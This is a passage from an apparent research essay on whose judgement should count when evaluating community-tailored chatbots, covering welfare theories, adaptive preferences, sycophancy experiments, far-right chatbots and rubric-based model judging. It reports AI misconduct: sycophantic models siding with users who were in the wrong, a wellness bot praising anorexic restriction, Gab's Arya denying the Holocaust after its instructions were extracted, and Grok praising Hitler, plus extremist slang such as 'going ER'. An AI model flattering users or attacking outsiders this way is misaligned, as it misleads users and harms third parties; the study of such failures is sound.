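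Desire theorists think people's lives go well when they get what they want. Most add that the desires must be informed, meaning that the person would still have them if she knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. Parfit showed that this may not be enough. He imagined an addictive drug that gives no pleasure but makes people wake each morning with an overwhelming desire for another dose, which they can always get. If every satisfied desire improves a life, becoming addicted would be good for them. Hardly anyone accepts this, and Parfit suggested counting people's desires about their lives as a whole instead.

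By that version, WellnessBot's reply clearly failed. The woman with anorexia may have wanted to hear that she had done well to stop eating, but she had joined a study of recovery and written down recovery goals. A critic can therefore fault the reply by her own standards, without appealing to a clinician's values.

According to objective list theories, some things, such as health and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. These theories give experts the most authority, but they also raise the question of who decides what belongs on the list. On a strict version, a worker who never joins his colleagues is missing something good for him even if he is perfectly content. Many philosophers doubt this and hold that a good such as friendship does little for someone who doesn't value it at all.

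The theories agree that praising a woman with anorexia for eating less is bad for her, since it threatens her happiness, her considered wishes and her health. They may disagree about the drinks, because a worker could be happiest at home but lack friends and, on reflection, want to know his colleagues better. An outsider who says that members are wrong about their own good has a much stronger case when the theories agree.

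### Preferences shaped by poor options

Even a stable and well-informed preference can be suspect because of how it formed. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable in which a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster used the term "adaptive preference" for a desire that people unknowingly scale down to fit what is available. He distinguished this from learning. People who have tried two ways of living and prefer one tend to keep that preference when their options change, while an adaptive preference tends to reverse once the missing option becomes available.

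An autistic worker who says he dislikes office parties may have learned this by going to twenty of them, or he may have decided it after years without an invitation. He would rate advice to stay at home the same in either case. Evaluators would learn more from how he responds to a real invitation to an event he could tolerate.

Martha Nussbaum focused more on what people lack than on how their desires arose. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she described malnourished women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and, before a government programme reached them, weren't angry about it. Their lack of complaint didn't mean they could do without the water. She proposed a list of things that everyone should be able to do, including being healthy and having relationships with others, though people needn't use these abilities. She distinguished fasting from starving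 because a person who fasts has the option of eating.

By this standard, a chatbot needn't push anyone to go for drinks, but it shouldn't make going seem impossible for autistic people. The standard is harder to apply to anorexia, because a woman with a full fridge may look like someone who is fasting even though her illness has taken away much of her ability to eat.

Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) warned against treating people with such preferences as if they couldn't think for themselves. People in bad situations often accept a loss in one part of life to protect something they value more. Khader argued that a preference deserves suspicion if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing and the person probably wouldn't have it under better conditions. Even then, outsiders should talk to the person before they act, because they may have misunderstood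 the trade-off.

The autistic workers' enthusiasm for GPT-4 seems to come more from a lack of better options than from having stopped wanting them. The woman who called the chatbot the only thing she could trust explained that not every employer is inclusive, but she still wanted a supportive workplace. The remedy for a preference like hers is to improve the alternatives, for instance by paying for job coaches. Taking away the chatbot would leave her worse off.

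### Asking again later

Developers have to judge outputs before philosophers agree on what is good for people. They can ask whether members still approve of an output after learning what its critics know and having time to think. This test leaves the decision with members while correcting for ignorance and haste.

Telling participants about the problems and asking for new ratings would also have taken little extra work in these studies. The job coach read the conversations only after the last session, so no participant could respond to her criticisms. Some might have changed their minds about advice that didn't plan for a supervisor saying no. Others might have told her that they already knew how supervisors react and wanted help with the wording. In the final interviews, Choi and colleagues told participants about WellnessBot's faulty replies, but they don't report asking anyone to rate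 it again.

Some people question for themselves whether a tool they like is good for them. In *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,984 social media posts from 2023 to 2025 about autistic people's experiences with ChatGPT. Many described benefits, such as getting started on tasks and softening blunt emails. But one user found it so helpful with messages that they could no longer send an email without it. They said it "felt like the ultimate masking" (masking means hiding autistic traits to fit in). Other users warned that ChatGPT agrees too readily with people who are trying to diagnose themselves.

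Users noticed these harms without an expert's help, but it took them time. The user with the emails would presumably have rated ChatGPT highly in the first week. Posts like this can't show how common such regret is, because people rarely post about a tool that works tolerably well. But they suggest that a developer should ask the same members again after a few months of use.

Reflection has its own weaknesses. Whoever supplies the information can influence the conclusion, as the considerate explanations did for Wohn and colleagues' interviewees. An illness that changes how someone thinks about food will also affect what she concludes on reflection. People who have recovered may be better judges, since they remember what the praise felt like and know what it led to. But they aren't a neutral sample either, because they exclude people who never recovered.

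### When the experts were wrong

Professionals who overrule people for their own good have a poor record. In 1880, an international congress of educators in Milan, nearly all of them hearing, resolved that schools should teach deaf children through speech instead of sign language. Deaf people objected from the start, but many schools banned signing, and generations of deaf children struggled to learn from lip movements what they could have learned easily from signs.

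The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. Many psychiatrists believed that gay people were unwell, partly because the gay people they met were their patients. Evelyn Hooker exposed the mistake in *The Adjustment of the Male Overt Homosexual* (1957). She gave experts the results of personality tests taken by 30 gay and 30 heterosexual men, none of them in therapy, and the experts couldn't tell which men were gay. A job coach may face a milder version of the same problem, because autistic people who manage well at work have less reason to visit one.

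Clinical writing about autism has also focused heavily on deficits. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) tested language models on myths about autism and found that the models did poorly on questions about autistic people's social and emotional lives. The paper links this to a literature that had long marginalised autistic voices. An expert trained on that literature could have the same blind spots as the model they are judging.

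Outsiders, including doctors, also tend to underestimate how good disabled people's lives are. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The Disability Paradox*, interviewed 153 disabled people. Of those with serious and persistent disabilities, 54.3% described their quality of life as good or excellent, although most observers would have expected it to be poor. Iezzoni and colleagues (2021) surveyed 714 American physicians, and about 82% said that people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than other people.

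The disabled people's answers might be adaptive preferences, or they might reflect a lower standard of "good". To test a related possibility, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues prompted 49 kidney patients on dialysis and 49 healthy people at random moments for a week to record how they felt (*Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, 2005). The two groups reported similar moods, though the healthy people expected life on dialysis to feel far worse. People have less opportunity to talk themselves into contentment when they report passing moods, but the patients could still have been using the scale differently.

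Elizabeth Barnes objected in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) that if disabled people's satisfaction counts as evidence that they have adapted, nothing they say could show that their lives are good. The same reasoning would discredit the satisfaction of non-disabled people, who are also attached to the only bodies they have known. An expert who suspects an adaptive preference therefore needs evidence beyond members' contentment.

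This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to discount members' ratings, but it has limits. People who live with a disability are well placed to say how their lives are going. However, whether a piece of advice will help or harm them is partly a question about causes, which living with a condition doesn't automatically answer. For example, a woman who rightly says her life is happy may still be wrong that low-calorie snacks are helping her recover.

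### Where the difficulty lies

Some disputes between members and professionals come from different ideas of what disability is. In the medical model, the difficulty lies in a person's condition, and help means treating or managing it. In the social model, which British disability activists developed in the 1970s, people have impairments, but society disables them by putting up barriers. A medical answer to the worker's dilemma might be to practise small talk or leave after an hour, while a social answer could be for the team to get to know each other somewhere quieter than a bar. Wohn and colleagues' models had to choose between "decline" and "join", so they couldn't suggest a lunch that everyone might enjoy.

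Jang and colleagues see the disagreement between their participants and the coach as an example of this conflict. They argue that practitioners usually encourage a workable degree of conformity, whereas the participants wanted an assistant that understood their perspective. A model would therefore disappoint autistic users if it learned only from coaches, but it would lack the coaches' knowledge if it learned only from users.

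The interpretation only partly fits the coach's comments. She criticised GPT-4 for assuming that its users were not autistic and for giving advice that could put an employer's needs above a worker's limits. The participants valued the chatbot partly because it helped them understand the unwritten rules of offices that weren't going to change for them. On these points, the coach was closer to the social model than the chatbot was.

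The social model suggests asking whether a harm would remain if everyone else behaved decently. A worker who avoids eye contact would lose nothing in an office where nobody minded, but a starving woman would be in danger however kindly people treated her. Experts therefore have a much stronger case for overruling members about eating disorders than about office manners.

In the office case, a person's interests also conflict with the group's. An autistic worker who follows advice to smile and look people in the eye may keep a job he needs. But if a chatbot gives thousands of autistic workers the same advice, their employers will have less reason to accept anything else. A coach who works with one client at a time could easily miss this effect, and so could a member rating a single reply.

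### Measuring what happens

When members and experts disagree, they are often predicting different outcomes. The participants expected GPT-4's advice to help them at work, but the coach expected some of it to cause trouble. A study could find out who was right by tracking what happens to people who take the advice.

Mental health services have settled a similar dispute with a randomised trial. Many professionals thought that people with severe mental illness needed lengthy preparation before taking an ordinary job, and some worried that the stress would make them ill. In *The Effectiveness of Supported Employment for People with Severe Mental Illness*, Burns, Catty and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned 312 patients in six European centres to one of two services. One offered conventional training first, while the other quickly looked for a job the patient wanted and supported them in it.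 Over 18 months, 55% of patients in the second group did some paid work, compared with 28% in the first. Despite the worry about stress, they were also less likely to return to hospital (20% against 31%).

This doesn't prove that cautious chatbots harm autistic workers, but a developer could test whether they do. It could randomly assign consenting users to a cautious or a more encouraging version and record their burnout, friendships and employment over six months. Autistic people could help choose and weight these measures. If members and coaches both rated a sample of replies at the start, the results would also show whose ratings better predicted the outcomes.

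Experiments suggest that people's ratings of AI advice are a poor guide to its effects. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) analysed data from an experiment with 572 people. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of any winnings to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody.

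People who talked to ChatGPT rated their adviser as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than people who talked to a human did, by about 0.9 standard deviations or more on each measure. ChatGPT wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, against about 65 from the human advisers, and gave more facts and reasons. It also agreed with people more often, which may have flattered them. Yet average donations did not differ significantly between people who talked to ChatGPT (£25.80), people who talked to a human (£28.30) and people who got no advice (£30.40).

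One reason is that ChatGPT and the human advisers gave similar recommendations. When ChatGPT suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, compared with £35.90 for the human advisers. Participants apparently rated ChatGPT higher because it presented similar advice better. A developer that relied on those ratings would overestimate how much its chatbot had changed what people do.

The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of AI advice, because its margins of error are wide enough that talking to ChatGPT could have lowered the average donation by as much as £10. The conversations also lasted only about four minutes, and people may be more open to advice about a job or an illness than about charity. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises a study by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes about matters such as health, careers and relationships. Many said afterwards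 that they had followed its advice, but the advice did not improve their well-being.

There is no correct amount to donate, so Maier and colleagues measured influence rather than benefit. A study of members' interests has to measure something that matters to their lives, and the choice of measure can decide the result. If a trial of workplace advice recorded only whether people kept their jobs, advice to hide every autistic trait might score best, even if it left people exhausted. Measuring exhaustion too would help, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh it against keeping a job.

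Rare harms are even harder to detect. If WellnessBot seriously harmed one user in 20, there would be about a 26% chance that none of the 26 women in the study was affected. If it harmed one in 200, more than a third of trials with 200 users would include nobody who was harmed. Researchers also could not ethically assign people with anorexia to a chatbot that praises them for eating less. Developers have to act on clinical judgement about such replies before anyone has measured the outcome, even if every user is satisfied.

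## When members approve and outsiders are harmed

A study that followed a chatbot's users for six months could show whether its advice was good for them, but it would miss the effects on everyone else. Members' ratings also leave out these effects. Suppose a chatbot writes two histories of the border dispute for people on one side of it, and one version accuses the neighbours of a massacre that never happened. If members give that version 4.6 out of 5 and the other 4.1, training on their ratings will push the model towards the false accusation, even though the neighbours, who have the most to lose, rated neither version.

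Giving members more information and time to think can correct ratings that go against their own interests, but it helps much less when the output harms outsiders. Members who follow bad advice eventually suffer for it, while a slander against people across the border does them little or no harm. Reflection will therefore change a member's rating of the slander only if she cares about those people or about the truth.

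### Flattery and the other person

The best experimental evidence concerns personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users and agree with them too readily. They first tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier on 11,587 prompts. On average, the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

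The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts from the forum, then read a reply telling them they were either right or wrong. The first experiment also varied the reply's tone, and the second varied whether participants thought a human or an AI had written it. In the third, participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or criticised them.

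The table gives the estimated effect of a flattering reply compared with a critical one, in points on roughly seven-point scales. "Willingness to repair" combines three questions about whether participants should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves.

| Measure | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
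|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants were roughly 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to repair the conflict after flattery. When they wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Yet participants rated the flattering replies about 9% to 15% higher for quality and trusted their source more. Those who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who thought a human had, but the reply influenced them just as much. A warmer tone made no significant difference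 to participants' willingness to repair the conflict.

This may be partly because flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A reader pleased with a reply may not notice the omission.

The live experiment probably overstates the effect of flattery, because it compared the flattering chatbot with a critical one and included no balanced adviser. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the critical chatbot was instructed to treat whatever the user had done as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so it may have talked some people into apologising for things that weren't their fault. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem, since Reddit's readers had already blamed the user, but people may find it easier to forgo an apology in an imagined conflict than in a real one. Nobody asked the other people in the real quarrels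 what they wanted, and the experiments measured users' intentions, not whether anyone reconciled. Still, a developer that chose between these chatbots by users' ratings would choose the flattering one, which made users less willing to apologise to the other person.

### From one person to a group

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were defending their own conduct, and their quarrels were not between groups. So the results don't show that members of a community would reward a chatbot for being unfair to outsiders.

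The problem could be worse for groups in one respect. A developer worried about flattery in private quarrels can ask people with no stake in them, like Reddit's readers, including other members of the user's group. But in the border dispute, every member belongs to one of the parties, so adding more members to the panel won't reduce their shared bias.

Groups may do better than individual users in other respects. Most people have less at stake in their nation's reputation than in whether they owe a friend an apology. Some members are married to outsiders or work with them, and others will mark down a history because it is false. If a panel meets, its other members can hear these people's views, while a user alone with a chatbot has no one else to hear from.

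Political disagreements fall somewhere between private quarrels and disputes among groups. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, using four language models and four political topics. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, they concluded that people's preference for sycophantic AI and failure to notice the sycophancy could create "echo chambers" that make attitudes more extreme. This makes it more plausible that the problem extends to groups, but people can hold an extreme view on a policy without wishing anyone harm.

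Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people on one side of a dispute to read a flattering or a balanced history, asking them to rate it, and then measuring how willing they were to compromise with the other side or hire someone from it. If the flattering history got higher ratings and made readers less willing to do either, the result would extend to that group.

### Chatbots made for one audience

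Several documented cases of chatbots that favour one audience and attack outsiders come from the American right. Gab is a far-right social network whose founder, Andrew Torba, calls himself a Christian nationalist. In early 2024 it launched a set of chatbots, including one that played Adolf Hitler. The journalist David Gilbert reported in *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust* that the default chatbot, Arya, revealed its instructions when prompted. It had been instructed to believe that "the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated" and to oppose vaccines.

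In July 2025, Gab let users of X, a much larger social network, summon Arya by tagging it. According to Blue Square Alliance Against Hate's *Gab AI*, people tagged it in over 92,000 posts within a few weeks, and it replied to 62% of them. The organisation, which campaigns against antisemitism, published examples in which Arya disputed the Holocaust's death toll, described the massacre of 7 October 2023 in Israel as a false flag and repeated the claim that Jews control the media.

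The organisation reached its verdict by reading examples, counting keywords and running the posts through its own tracking system. The examples are strong evidence, because Holocaust denial is false whoever judges it. The counts are much weaker evidence. About a quarter of Arya's posts matched the tracking system, but it flags topics such as Jewish culture and Israel, so it would also flag a reply that corrected a Holocaust denier. "Israel" was the chatbot's third most common keyword, partly because of what people asked about. A team could estimate the rate of hostile replies by having several people grade a random sample.

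In *Right-Wing Chatbots Turbocharge America's Political and Cultural Wars*, the journalists Myers and Thompson (2025) found other faults in Arya and another chatbot, Enoch. According to a summary of their report, the chatbots called protests political violence while playing down the actions of violent right-wing groups.

But Arya may follow its makers' politics less closely than they advertise. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a 2026 Washington Post test in which Arya gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one. A developer's description of its audience is therefore a poor guide to what the chatbot will write. Arya could still be antisemitic, since a chatbot can argue for higher taxes in one reply and deny the Holocaust in the next, so a test of average political leaning can miss hostility towards a particular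 group.

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, is a less clear case because it serves everyone on X. The New York Times put 41 political questions to versions of Grok with different standing instructions and found that xAI had adjusted the public version to favour conservative positions, sometimes in response to Musk's complaints, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. In July 2025, a troll account on X called children who had died in a flood "future fascists". When a user then asked Grok which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", it named Hitler as the man to handle "vile anti-white hate". It also embraced the name "MechaHitler", according to PolitiFact. Torba told Gab's users that this was a glimpse of something Arya offered "not as a temporary bug, but as a foundational feature".

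Torba's approval doesn't show that Gab's users approve, and none of these reports includes their ratings. GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, provides some evidence of what part of the audience wants. It describes a belief among far-right users, which they call "Tay's Law", that any sufficiently advanced AI will become a white supremacist. Tay was a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist abuse within hours of its release in 2016. People who hold this belief would probably take a hostile reply as a sign that the chatbot is honest, and rate the reply highly.

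Gab wrote some of Arya's hostility into the chatbot's instructions, and no one has shown that any of it came from training on members' ratings. The case therefore shows that a chatbot built for one audience can harm other people while its maker considers it a success, but not that member panels generally push chatbots toward such harm. The critics were also looking for antisemitism, so their reports are weak evidence of how often chatbots for other audiences attack other outsiders.

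### Threats that outsiders can't read

Outsiders can easily recognise Holocaust denial, but some hostile language is much harder for them to understand. For *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) collected 19.4 million posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynist one. Both communities use a vocabulary that shuts out or misleads outsiders. On Incels, "going ER" means committing a mass murder of women, after the initials of a killer whom members admire. Meta's Llama 3.3 translated it as experiencing "extreme emotional distress or rage".

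A woman asked to rate a chatbot for this community could make the same mistake. She might read a reply that encourages someone to "go ER" as clumsy sympathy and approve it, even though she is one of the people it threatens. Members would understand the reply but may not want to explain it.

People can learn a community's vocabulary without joining it. de Kock and colleagues hired doctoral researchers in sociology who specialise in these communities' online language. The researchers saw each candidate word in ten posts and judged whether someone's using it would make them more likely to think that person belonged to the community. Of 3,050 candidates from each forum, they accepted 1,401 for Incels and 399 for Stormfront. In a trial on 50 words per forum, the researchers agreed well with one of the paper's authors. Cohen's kappa was 0.76 and 0.79 (like alpha, kappa is 1 for perfect agreement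 and 0 for agreement no better than chance). But only one researcher judged each full list, so individual mistakes could remain.

Context helped the language model too. Llama 3.3 correctly defined 44.7% of words from Incels when it had no example posts, and 90.3% when it had ten posts for each word. Newer models may do better without examples, but these communities keep inventing words, so any model's knowledge will go out of date.

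Insider vocabulary isn't always hostile. For example, "You should gymcel to looksmaxx" is advice to exercise to look better. An evaluator who treated every such word as a threat would amplify the harm by reporting ordinary conversations about exercise as dangerous. Outsiders therefore need an interpreter both to recognise threats and to avoid false alarms.

### The harm principle

These cases suggest that non-members should have some protection, but they don't show how much. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several principles for deciding this. Arya's replies about Jews on X are a useful test of those principles because Arya's makers and the people its replies target want opposite things.

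In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, suggest that this principle could permit people to personalise a chatbot as long as doing so harms nobody else. A community could then have a chatbot that prays with its members, expresses their political views or makes jokes that outsiders don't find funny.

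The principle is harder to apply to speech, because words usually do harm through what listeners later do. Mill thought a newspaper should be free to claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state could punish someone for saying this to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Arya's replies fall between these cases. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *MechaHitler and the New Age of Digital Antisemitism* describes a user getting Grok and Gab's chatbot to argue over the blood libel, the medieval lie that Jews murder Christian children. That accusation has led to massacres, so there is good reason to fear its return. But an attack is hard to trace to a particular reply, and much of what Arya writes might escape punishment under Mill's newspaper standard.

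However, Mill's harm principle is more useful for deciding what regulators should forbid than which output is best, because Mill was asking when society may use force or social pressure. A developer decides what to build, so it can refuse to produce slander without showing that the slander would cause a riot. Nobody would ban a chatbot for depriving someone of an apology, but a developer could count that loss when it compares two models.

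### A voice for everyone affected

Another approach gives outsiders a vote, based on the all-affected principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces the principle's appeal to the intuition that I should have a say in decisions that "significantly affect my life". Fung and Gray, introducing a collection of essays on the principle, describe people who have no democratic way to influence state decisions that profoundly affect their interests. The neighbours in the border dispute have the same complaint about the chatbot.

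The political philosopher Robert Goodin defended a very broad version of the all-affected principle in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007). A narrow version is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. Goodin therefore includes everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. He accepts in *Democratically Binding* (2011) that this means giving almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. He thinks including too many people does no damage, because those with no stake will vote at random and won't change the result.

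The principle gives Jewish people a say in what Arya writes about them, which is clearly better than asking only Gab's users. But a vote may not protect them, because they make up about 0.2% of the world's population. A vote could fail even a minority with a much larger share of the panel. If 900 members and 100 neighbours vote on the history of the border dispute, and 60% of the members approve it but every neighbour rejects it, it can still pass with 54% support.

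Goodin notes that requiring more than a simple majority can protect a permanent minority. A developer could also count each group's votes separately, or rank outputs by how much groups on both sides agree about them.

Goodin's argument that extra voters do no harm doesn't apply well to ratings. He acknowledges in a footnote that unaffected voters are a concern if they don't vote randomly, and people with nothing at stake in another community's jokes or prayers will mark down what they find strange or distasteful. If there are many of them, they will outvote the people the chatbot is for. Warren's word "significantly" would exclude most of them, although someone would then have to decide whose interests are significant.

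Goodin also argues that people who can't vote, such as young children and future generations, need guardians who know their interests and are willing to act on them. This idea suits private quarrels well, because a developer can't show a user's confidential conversation to the friend it concerns. The developer could instead ask some raters to read consenting users' conversations as if they were the friend, and score how fairly the AI's reply treats the friend. Unlike the user, these raters would have a reason to notice when the reply never mentions the friend's side.

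### Bounds on personalisation

Giving outsiders a vote on every output would be slow and expensive. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, propose setting limits in advance and letting users choose freely within them. They divide the limits into three tiers:

| Tier | What it covers | Who sets or applies it |
|---|---|---|
| One | Content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material and threats of violence | The company that provides the model must block it |
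| Two | Further restrictions and requirements, such as presenting several views on a contentious topic | The model's provider, or the company that builds an application on it |
| Three | The user's own preferences, such as a sarcastic tone | The user |

A lower tier can't override a higher one. If the model's provider blocks bomb-making advice at the first tier, neither an application nor a user can unblock it. This is sensible for a chatbot that serves many communities. A religious group could choose the chatbot's tone and theology but not have it threaten the group's critics.

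Arya is a harder test of this framework. Kirk and colleagues' 2023 paper already mentions Gab's wish to train a "Christian LLM" as a sign of growing fragmentation. Holocaust denial is generally legal in the United States, so the first tier allows it there. In Germany, where it can be a crime, the first tier would block it. Gab controls the second tier and wants the content, and any users who share Torba's views will ask for it at the third. The framework's protection of Jewish people therefore depends on national law and the developer's goodwill.

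Kirk and colleagues recognise this weakness. They write that the framework assumes companies will act in good faith or face regulation. They also note that people can build their own applications with openly available models. In the 2024 paper, they say a racist or extremist model risks serious harm, but they also expect that one developer will allow far-right or far-left values that another would prohibit. The tiers assign responsibility for the limits but don't specify what the limits should be.

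Another company may be able to help when the developer won't. Kirk and colleagues compare their tiers to "stacked moderation", in which app stores and hosting companies indirectly moderate the services that depend on them. X could stop Arya from replying to its users, even though it can't change what Arya writes on Gab. That would spare people on X from seeing the replies, but it would not protect Jewish people from whatever Gab's users do after reading Arya's answers there.

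### The outsider's veto

If outsiders could veto any output that offended them, they could suppress a great deal of harmless speech. Suppose that 20 outside groups each object to 5% of what a community's chatbot writes, and that their objections are independent. Only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the chatbot's outputs would escape a veto.

Minorities have particular reason to fear an outsider veto, because most outsiders belong to the majority. A gay community's chatbot might offend conservative believers by discussing relationships, and the believers' chatbot might offend gay people by explaining religious doctrine. In Goyal and colleagues' study, some outsiders objected to the comment about "the gay members of my family", which expressed concern for gay people. With a veto, they could have removed it in the name of protecting gay people. Outsiders could also veto every use of a slur, including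 by members who have reclaimed it.

Kirk and colleagues (2024) cite a similar argument from content moderation that users should control what they see, even if other people would find it offensive, except for the most harmful and illegal material. This argument works best for content seen only by people who chose it. Arya's replies on X appear in public conversations, where people who didn't choose a far-right chatbot may see them.

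### Telling offence from harm

An evaluator has to distinguish offence from harm to protect outsiders without giving them a veto. Offence is an unpleasant reaction to what someone says or does. Harm is damage to a person's interests, such as safety, income or reputation, and can happen without the person noticing.

One rough test is whether people would be worse off even if they never saw the output. The neighbours could lose their homes because of a false history they never read. A Catholic who never sees the comment calling the Church disgusting probably loses nothing. The comment congratulating Uganda on fighting "violent homosexuality" also offended only some of the raters in Saakyan and colleagues' study, but it endorses a campaign against gay people, who could suffer from support for that campaign without reading the comment. The test therefore gives a reason to distinguish between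 two comments that a veto would treat alike.

The test has gaps. Threats and harassment do much of their damage because the target sees them. A joke that seems merely offensive may, if repeated enough, change how people treat its targets. Offence can matter even when it isn't harm. Joel Feinberg's *Offense to Others* (1985) weighs how intense and lasting an offence is, and how easily people could have avoided it, against the value of the conduct that caused it. On that view, an insulting joke is more serious in a public thread on X than in a private chat.

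Neither members nor outsiders should decide alone what counts as harm. Outsiders know what they stand to lose, but if only harm counts, they have an incentive to describe anything they dislike as harm. Members know what their words usually mean, but they have an incentive to dismiss real harm as mere dislike. Experts can settle some of the facts. A historian can check whether the massacre happened, and an experiment like the one on willingness to hire could measure whether a joke changes anyone's behaviour.

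An external evaluator, or a court where the law applies, should make the final decision about a serious objection. The objector would have to identify who could be harmed and how, and the evaluator would publish its reasons. This gives outsiders a hearing without letting them block whatever they dislike. The evaluator would need authority to act without the developer's consent, since Gab is unlikely to hire one that would condemn Arya. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require sycophancy audits before a model is released, and these audits could also check how the model treats people outside the conversation.

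An evaluator that only responded to complaints would still miss the coded threats, because a woman who has never heard of "going ER" can't object to it. The evaluator would have to look for such language itself, with help from people who know the community well enough to understand it.

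## Dividing the judgement among several judges

Even an evaluator with the final say over outsiders' objections would depend on historians for the facts and on members for what their words mean. Perhaps, then, each judge should decide only some of the questions, which is the fourth position.

The best argument for dividing the judgement is that the four meanings of serving a group well take different knowledge to judge. The woman on warfarin is the better judge of the dishes the chatbot suggests, while a dietitian is more likely to notice a missing warning about leafy greens. Neither is likely to send the same request with other regions in it, which is necessary to learn whether people from those regions get worse menus.

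The judges of the four meanings should also have different kinds of authority. The dietitian can insist that the chatbot mention the risk, but the woman may still eat the greens and ask her doctor to adjust her dose. People across a border deserve a hearing about a text that accuses them, even if they aren't good historians.

Different kinds of judges also make different mistakes, so a panel of ten dietitians may gain more from adding a patient than from adding another dietitian. Hall and colleagues' advice to recruit both locals and outsiders relies on the same idea.

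But combining judges doesn't always help. In the Indonesian experiment, the hybrid method made as many errors as the residents did alone and left people less satisfied. Residents and surveyors were both judging who was poor, but they defined poverty differently. Dividing the judgement is more promising when each judge answers a separate question.

### Members supply the criteria and a model applies them

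Members can decide what counts as good while a machine does the checking. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* with 10 blind and low-vision people in the UK, nine people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight from neighbouring Kerala. Each community considered pictures of two objects that matter to it.

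In online workshops, participants looked at the pictures one at a time, or heard them described if they were blind, and said whether each could represent the object to the public, and why. They then listed the features that mattered most. The researchers turned the answers into rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria. A guide cane, for instance, must have white sections and a tip, and it mustn't look like a wooden walking stick, which is used mostly by sighted people. A picture passes only if it meets every criterion. GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 50 new AI-generated pictures of each object, and a researcher checked the same pictures by hand.

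GPT-4o's verdict matched the researcher's for 78% to 88% of the pictures, depending on the object. But most of the pictures were bad, so a judge that rejected every picture would also have scored well. The last column gives that judge's score.

| Object | Passed the researcher's check | GPT-4o matched the researcher | Rejecting everything would match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% |
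| Braille notetaker (an electronic device for reading and writing braille) | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o did clearly better than rejecting every picture only for the guide cane. It approved about ten of the 50 notetaker pictures, and roughly three-quarters of those approvals were wrong. It could tell whether a cane was white (98% agreement) but not whether braille dots formed valid cells (39%), which decides whether anyone could read them. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may recognize shapes better. The problem extends to stories, where none of the five models that Ochieng and colleagues used as scorers significantly tracked the AmaXhosa representatives' scores.

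A model's verdict may also depend on the wording of the criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the wording of a criterion, without the answer being judged, predicts an LLM judge's verdict better than chance. This needn't be a fault, since few answers will meet a demanding criterion, but it is a reason to test a rubric in several wordings.

Members contributed a preference that the machine could not have inferred. Braille notetakers come with either a braille or an ordinary keyboard, so pictures of both are accurate. The blind participants consistently preferred pictures with braille keyboards, which emphasise touch and support their campaign for public spending on accessible technology. Yet the published rubric accepts either keyboard. It also omits red reflective tape on guide canes, because participants disagreed about it and the researchers left out highly contested criteria.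 Members can at least see what is missing from a rubric, which they cannot do with a Community Scorer. But the researchers chose the rubric's criteria, and Johnson and colleagues themselves describe the members' role as consultation.

### Juries of simulated raters

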